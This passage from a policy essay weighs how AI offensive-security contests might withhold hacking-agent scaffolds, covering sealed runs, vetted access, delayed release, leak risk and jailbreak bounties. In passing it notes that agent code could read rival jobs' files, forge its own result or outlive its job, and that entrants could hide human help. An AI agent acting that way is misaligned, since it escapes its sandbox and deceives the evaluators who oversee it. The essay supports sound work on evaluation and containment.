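An organiser can release a private method later only if it has a copy and the right to publish it. If the entrant keeps the only copy, the entrant decides whether to release it. Defenders also lose something by waiting, because a scaffold that would have helped them in March may be obsolete by December. If nobody is responsible for the release, it may come very late, as it did with DARPA's contest data, or never.

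### What researchers already withhold

Researchers who build hacking agents face the same choice, and some have published their policies. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) propose that makers should withhold a tool if it makes malicious use easier by much more than it helps defence. They acknowledge that some ethical traditions favour building in restrictions while others favour open release. They also warn that keeping source code closed gives only partial protection, because language models can turn a compiled program back into readable code.

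Two 2026 studies of AI agents released their test harnesses but withheld attacks. *Baselines Before Architecture* tested general coding agents on deliberately vulnerable websites. Its researchers also published their configuration files and results, but not the full logs, which contained collections of working attacks. *MobileCybench* tested agents on 13 real applications. Its researchers withheld the agents' attacks and logs, along with details of flaws that the applications' maintainers had not yet fixed.

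In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a self-spreading program directed by an AI agent and tested it on an isolated network. They withheld the code and left important parts of the agent's design out of the paper, but said they would release the test environment.

Although these policies differ, in each case the researchers withheld the part that would have helped an attacker most. The coding agents in *Baselines Before Architecture* were already available to anyone, so the harness gave an attacker little. In the work by Guan and colleagues, the harness supplied knowledge that a small open-weight model lacked, which let the model do much more. In a CTF, the attacks are nearly useless outside the contest because they work only on invented puzzles, so the parts worth protecting are the scaffold and any logs detailed enough for someone to rebuild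 it.

### Publishing scores only

In the simplest design, entrants run their own agents and submit flags. The organiser sees the flags and submission times, the public sees the ranking, and only the entrant sees the code. This requires almost nothing from the organiser beyond what an ordinary contest does.

The main weakness is that a flag looks the same whether an agent found it, a person found it or someone copied it from a website. In March 2026 Tenzai, a startup that sells automated penetration testing, announced that its agent had ranked in the top 1% on six CTF platforms. SecurityBrief UK's *AI agent from Tenzai ranks in top 1% of global CTFs* (2026) reports the company's comparison with more than 125,000 human participants, and OODA Loop puts the cost at $5,000. Tenzai did not release the code. It said that solutions to some of the challenges were restricted, so the models were less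 likely to have seen them in training. For the other challenges, outsiders can't easily tell how much the agent worked out for itself. The percentile also depends on how many casual players the platforms count.

Organisers can ask for more evidence than a flag. CSAW, a student-run cybersecurity event, supplied the correct flags along with its challenges, so submitting one didn't show that a team had solved the challenge. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) says the organisers required conversation logs or a full record of the agent's actions, and code from teams with autonomous agents. Reviewers checked that each flag followed from what the agent had seen. A team got no points for a challenge if the record didn't explain how the agent reached the correct flag. In the main 2025 contest, 75 teams registered, 38 took part and 22 submitted at least one valid solution.

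Logs make cheating harder, but an entrant who runs the agent can still solve a puzzle by hand and add a hint to the agent's instructions before the recorded run. CSAW's organisers also received a copy of the code, so entrants needed to know what would happen to it. One clause of CSAW's *Agentic Automated CTF 2025* (2025) allows entrants to use a private repository shared with the organisers, but another requires all competitors to open-source their code and data. A team that wants to keep its methods private could reasonably refuse to enter under those rules.

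Methods can also leak during play. In attack-and-defence contests, teams break into one another's systems, and rivals can study the network traffic. SRLabs, a security company whose staff competed in the 2025 DEF CON finals, reports that many teams disguise their traffic to stop others from copying their attacks. Rivals usually copy a single attack this way rather than a scaffold, but organisers still can't promise full privacy.

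### Sealed submissions

In a sealed contest, entrants hand over the agent and the organiser runs it. The closest example is HalCTF, which AI Village, a group that runs AI events at the DEF CON hacking conference, designed for 2026. According to AI Village's *HalCTF Player Preview*, a run works like this:

1. A team packages its agent with all the software it needs and uploads it.
2. The platform puts the agent in a queue, then starts it in an isolated environment with no internet access. The agent can reach only the target, the scoring system and a set of models that the organisers host.
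3. The team can watch the agent's output or stop the run, but can't send it anything.
4. The platform checks flags automatically and records everything the agent does.

In HalCTF, a person can't help the agent during a run, and the agent can't look up the answer online. But teams can submit as often as they like, so a person can watch an agent fail, work out the solution and build it into the next version. An organiser can prevent this by freezing each team's final version and running it on challenges that no team has seen.

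Testing agents on unseen challenges can change which one scores highest. In Berkeley RDI Center's *AgentCTF × AgentXploit* (2026), the organisers reran each team's agent on ten public tasks and ten hidden ones. They published each agent's average for the public tasks and for all 20, from which the hidden average can be calculated. DeoGaze had the highest public average, 4.9, but only 3.1 on the hidden tasks. Lyraix AI averaged 4.2 on both, which was the highest score on the hidden tasks. DeoGaze's lower hidden score does not mean that it cheated, since a team can tune an agent too closely to its practice tasks in good faith.

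A sealed run alone does not keep the method private. The HalCTF preview has no rule on whether teams may publish their code afterwards, and no explanation of what the organisers will do with the uploaded agents. A contest that promises privacy needs rules on both, including when the organiser will delete its copies.

The organiser also has to protect entries from one another. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), which describes a kit for testing coding agents, notes that an agent's code might try to read other jobs' files, reach the network, use up the machine's resources, forge its own result or keep running after its job has ended. In a sealed contest, code that read another job's files could steal a rival's scaffold.

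Prompts can also leak, because the company that runs a closed model receives every instruction an agent's scaffold sends to it. HalCTF avoids this by hosting the models itself, but most of them are small and open. It also gives bonus points for using smaller models and penalises heavy use. Those rules are sensible for a contest with limited computing power, but they make the scores a poor guide to the most that AI can do.

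Running every entry is expensive, especially if people have to supervise. At Pwn2Own, a contest for breaking into widely used software, Zero Day Initiative rules give each contestant three ten-minute attempts and don't allow any interaction once an attempt has started. Staff watch every attempt. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the contest ran out of places for the first time. For the next contest, the Zero Day Initiative planned to close registration at 80 entries. An automated queue can handle far more entries, although teams may have to wait.

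### Disclosure to evaluators and model developers

An organiser can give the winning code to a government evaluator, the company whose model the agent used, or both. The evaluator can run the agent on new tasks, which is a stronger check than reading logs, and try it with later models. The company can look for similar activity among its customers or tighten its safeguards before the next release.

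AI companies already run confidential bounties, though mostly for jailbreaks, ways of getting around a model's safeguards. OpenAI (2025) launched one for biology in July 2025. Participants had to be invited or approved, and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept those terms. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme and raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. An invitation-only programme need not be secret, though. Anthropic (2025) also limited a bounty to invited people, but said it did so to respond to submissions quickly.

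These bounties are a useful model for contracts, but they solve an easier problem. A developer that learns of a jailbreak can train its model or filters to resist it, but can't do the same against a scaffold that also works with other companies' models.

The word "findings" in OpenAI's terms would also be a problem in a contest meant to inform the public. If an outside team found that a model was much better at hacking than its developer had announced, the agreement could stop the team from saying so. A contest contract could keep only the method confidential and guarantee the organiser's right to publish the score, even if the developer objects. Sending the code to a government evaluator as well would make it harder for a developer to play down a bad result.

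Under this design, a model developer that sells its own coding agent could learn from a startup's scaffold and put the startup out of business. A contract can limit the developer to using the scaffold for safety testing, but the startup would have trouble proving a breach. Many entrants may therefore prefer to deal only with a government evaluator, or ask for a licence fee that reflects the risk.

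### Access for vetted defenders

The organiser could also give the scaffold to approved security companies, researchers and operators of important systems. Guan and colleagues' university is setting up a similar process, through which qualified researchers can apply for the code if they pass vetting and agree on how they may use it. The team also informed several Canadian government bodies before publishing. The application process was not ready when the paper appeared in June 2026, so an organiser that wants to offer such access should probably arrange it before the contest.

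Every additional copy increases the risk of a leak. If each of n recipients has an independent chance q of leaking the code in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is:

P(leak) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose q, the chance that any one recipient leaks the scaffold, is 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10% with ten recipients, 39% with 50 and 87% with 200. Sharing the scaffold with 200 recipients is therefore close to publishing it, except that it would reach only the defenders on the organiser's list and any criminals who obtain the leak. Giving each recipient a slightly different copy would help the organiser identify the source of a leak but would not reverse it.

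The organiser could help defenders without giving them the code. It could run the scaffold on a practice network and give recordings of the traffic to companies that write detection rules. It could also test defenders' systems, after checking that they own them, and send back a report. Either way, the only copy of the code would stay with the organiser. But testing defenders' systems would mean running a penetration-testing service, which requires staff and brings legal liability.

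### Delayed release

Many contests keep entries private only for a limited time:

- In a contest for attacks on AI agents, Gray Swan, an AI security company, told participants to keep their submissions private until 30 days after the event.
- Pwn2Own gives software makers 90 days to release repairs before it makes the flaws public, as Security Boulevard (2026) explains.
- In the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA gave each team data only on its own system between rounds, and the teams released their code after the final.
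- *Contain, Conform, Compare* describes an agent entered in a competition that was still running. Its makers withheld the agent and its prompts, and planned to release the agent on 3 December 2026.

These delays mostly keep a competition fair or give someone time to fix a flaw. Neither purpose helps an organiser decide how long to withhold a scaffold, because it will be about as dangerous on day 91 as on day 90 unless something else has changed.

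Tying the release to an event makes more sense. *MobileCybench* will add each withheld flaw to its public test after a fix becomes available. Similarly, an organiser could publish a winning scaffold once a free tool works about as well. To check this, the organiser could keep some challenges in reserve and, every three months, run the winning scaffold and the best free alternatives on them with the same model. If the winner's lead fell from 25 percentage points to three over nine months, publishing the scaffold would then add little for attackers. The reserve should include a large practice network, because two scaffolds that tie on short puzzles can differ greatly on a long intrusion.

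Under such a rule, defenders get the scaffold only once it is no longer much better than what they already have. By then, it mainly lets them check the original result. An organiser who wants defenders to have the scaffold while it is still better than their own tools needs to combine a delayed public release with earlier access for vetted users.

| Design | Who has the code | How organisers catch cheating | What can leak | Main cost |
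|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | The entrant | Poorly, unless they require logs | Logs, and attacks visible to rivals in live play | Very little |
| Sealed submission | The entrant and organiser | They run the agent on unseen tasks | Stored entries, and prompts sent to an outside model | Computing and secure hosting |
| Disclosure to evaluators and developers | Also a few named institutions | Evaluators rerun the agent | Copies at each institution, and ideas a developer could reuse | Licences and legal work |
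| Vetted access | Also approved defenders | Defenders can test it themselves | Any copy, so the risk grows with the list | Vetting and support |
| Delayed release | Eventually everyone | Anyone can rerun it after release | An early copy, before the release date | Repeated testing, and a wait for defenders |

### The $7,500 contest under sealed rules

Palisade's first contest would have been fairly easy to seal, because agents could solve all 20 challenges without contacting another machine. In the real contest, entrants could run their own agents, and Petrov and Volkov describe no check for hidden human help. A sealed version could work as follows:

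1. Palisade publishes some practice challenges and a contract that explains who will see the code.
2. Each outside team uploads one finished agent. Palisade publishes a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file.
3. Palisade runs every agent three times on 20 unseen challenges, with the same limits on time and spending. It runs its own two agents in the same way for comparison.
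4. Reviewers read the log behind each solved challenge.
5. Palisade publishes the scores, models, budgets and number of attempts. It passes the best outside entry to a government evaluator and deletes the rest.
6. Every three months, a named panel compares that entry with free tools and decides whether to release it.

The Berkeley contest allowed $10 of model use and 15 minutes for each task. The table uses these limits as a starting point and shows the most that seven agents could spend on 20 challenges.

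| Limit for each attempt | Model use, one attempt | Model use, three attempts | Running time, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 and 15 minutes | $1,400 | $4,200 | 105 hours |
| $50 and 2 hours | $7,000 | $21,000 | 840 hours |

With ten agents running at once, the version with low limits would take about half a day and the one with higher limits three and a half days. The low limits might cut off agents that would have succeeded with more time, which would lead to the kind of underestimate of AI that the contest was meant to prevent. With the higher limits, model use would cost nearly three times as much as the prizes.

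Checking also takes time. The seven agents solved 122 challenges between them in the real contest. If a reviewer needed 15 minutes to check the log for each solve, checking all 122 would take about 30 hours.

None of the real contest's main findings depends on publishing a scaffold, so a sealed version with the same scores would have supported them too. It would also have been better evidence that the agents worked alone. Palisade would have started every agent itself, so Claude would not have lost 32 minutes to its researcher's move.

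It is less clear that sealed rules would have kept anything useful from attackers. CAI existed before the contest, and its developers wanted to publish it. A contest can't reasonably claim control over a company's whole product for a $750 prize. Palisade could have asked Imperturbable's developer to keep 17 hours of prompt changes private, but those changes were small and suited to two kinds of puzzle. Sealed rules would matter more in a contest with enough money to pay for new work on realistic networks, because an entrant might then build something attackers don't already have.

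### Objections to secrecy

**Keeping methods private may reduce the number of entrants.** None of the nine startups that Palisade invited accepted, even though they could have kept their code. More developers would presumably refuse if they had to hand it over. Those who believe in openness might also refuse, and losing even one of them can spoil a result, as losing CAI would have done in Cyber Apocalypse. CSAW's expert contest, which required a fully autonomous agent and a copy of its code, attracted two teams in 2025, though the work involved may have put people off more than the code requirement did.

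Larger prizes can bring in some of the missing teams. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that the contest paid $1,298,250 for 47 previously unknown flaws and had more applicants than it could handle, even though it held back the details of the flaws. Winners still got public credit. Tenzai likewise got publicity from its ranking without releasing any code, so a startup that wants to attract customers may be content with a verified score. An invitation-only bounty at Anthropic had 183 active participants over two months, while HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 in a later public one. The two bounties tested different systems, however, so these numbers don't show how many people the invitation requirement kept out.

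**Outsiders can't check a private result.** *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, argues that others can't reproduce a finding when its codebase is withheld. It also cites work suggesting that evaluators with restricted access are more likely to miss dangers. A contract can let a second evaluator, chosen by someone other than the organiser, rerun the winning entry and publish its own score. If the code becomes public later, anyone can use the digital fingerprint to confirm that it is the version that competed. Until then, outsiders have to trust the two evaluators. An organiser can reduce that reliance by publishing used challenges, so that other teams can try to match the score with their own scaffolds.

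**Private contests concentrate knowledge in a few organisations.** The evaluator and perhaps a few AI companies would know how to get the most from a model, while universities and smaller countries would not. A government that collected winning scaffolds might also use them in its own hacking operations. Contracts can forbid this, but outsiders would be unlikely to discover a breach. Sharing entries among evaluators in several countries would spread the knowledge more widely but increase the risk of a leak. The organiser could also publish general lessons, such as whether memory or planning mattered more, which would help other researchers but give little help to attackers who can't program.

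**Keeping methods private may leave defenders without useful tools.** Vetted access can solve much of this problem for large security companies, which can then pass on the benefits as detection rules and fixes. It helps less with a school or small hospital that wants to test its own network but would never get through an approval process. A testing service run by the organiser might reach some of these, and delayed release would eventually reach the rest. The case for secrecy is weaker for a tool that mainly writes patches, which makes DARPA's choice to publish easier to defend.

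**The organiser can't stop entrants from publishing afterwards.** Under scores-only rules it has almost no influence, because the entrants own their code and have promised nothing. A confidentiality contract helps, but suing a developer in another country over a free program would be slow and expensive, and by then people would have copies. Organisers could pay half of each prize when the contest ends and the rest a year later if the winner has not published. This works only if the second payment is worth more to the winner than the publicity from a release, and it gives losing teams no reason to wait.

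Buying the work is more reliable. At the AI Security Institute's hourly rates, Imperturbable's 17 hours of development would cost £1,700 to £3,400, a small fraction of what a project like CAI costs. Exclusive rights would probably cost more, since the developer would give up future sales. An organiser with a limited budget could test every entry and buy only those that clearly beat the free tools, since keeping the others private would achieve little.

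A contest's contract doesn't bind people who never entered. Hackread reports that when Pwn2Own ran out of places in 2026, dozens of rejected researchers began releasing their findings elsewhere. One group had prepared 86 flaws, which it was sending to the software makers and describing online. Teams turned away from an AI contest could release their scaffolds in the same way. The organiser could offer those teams a later testing date and a small payment in return for keeping their code private until then.
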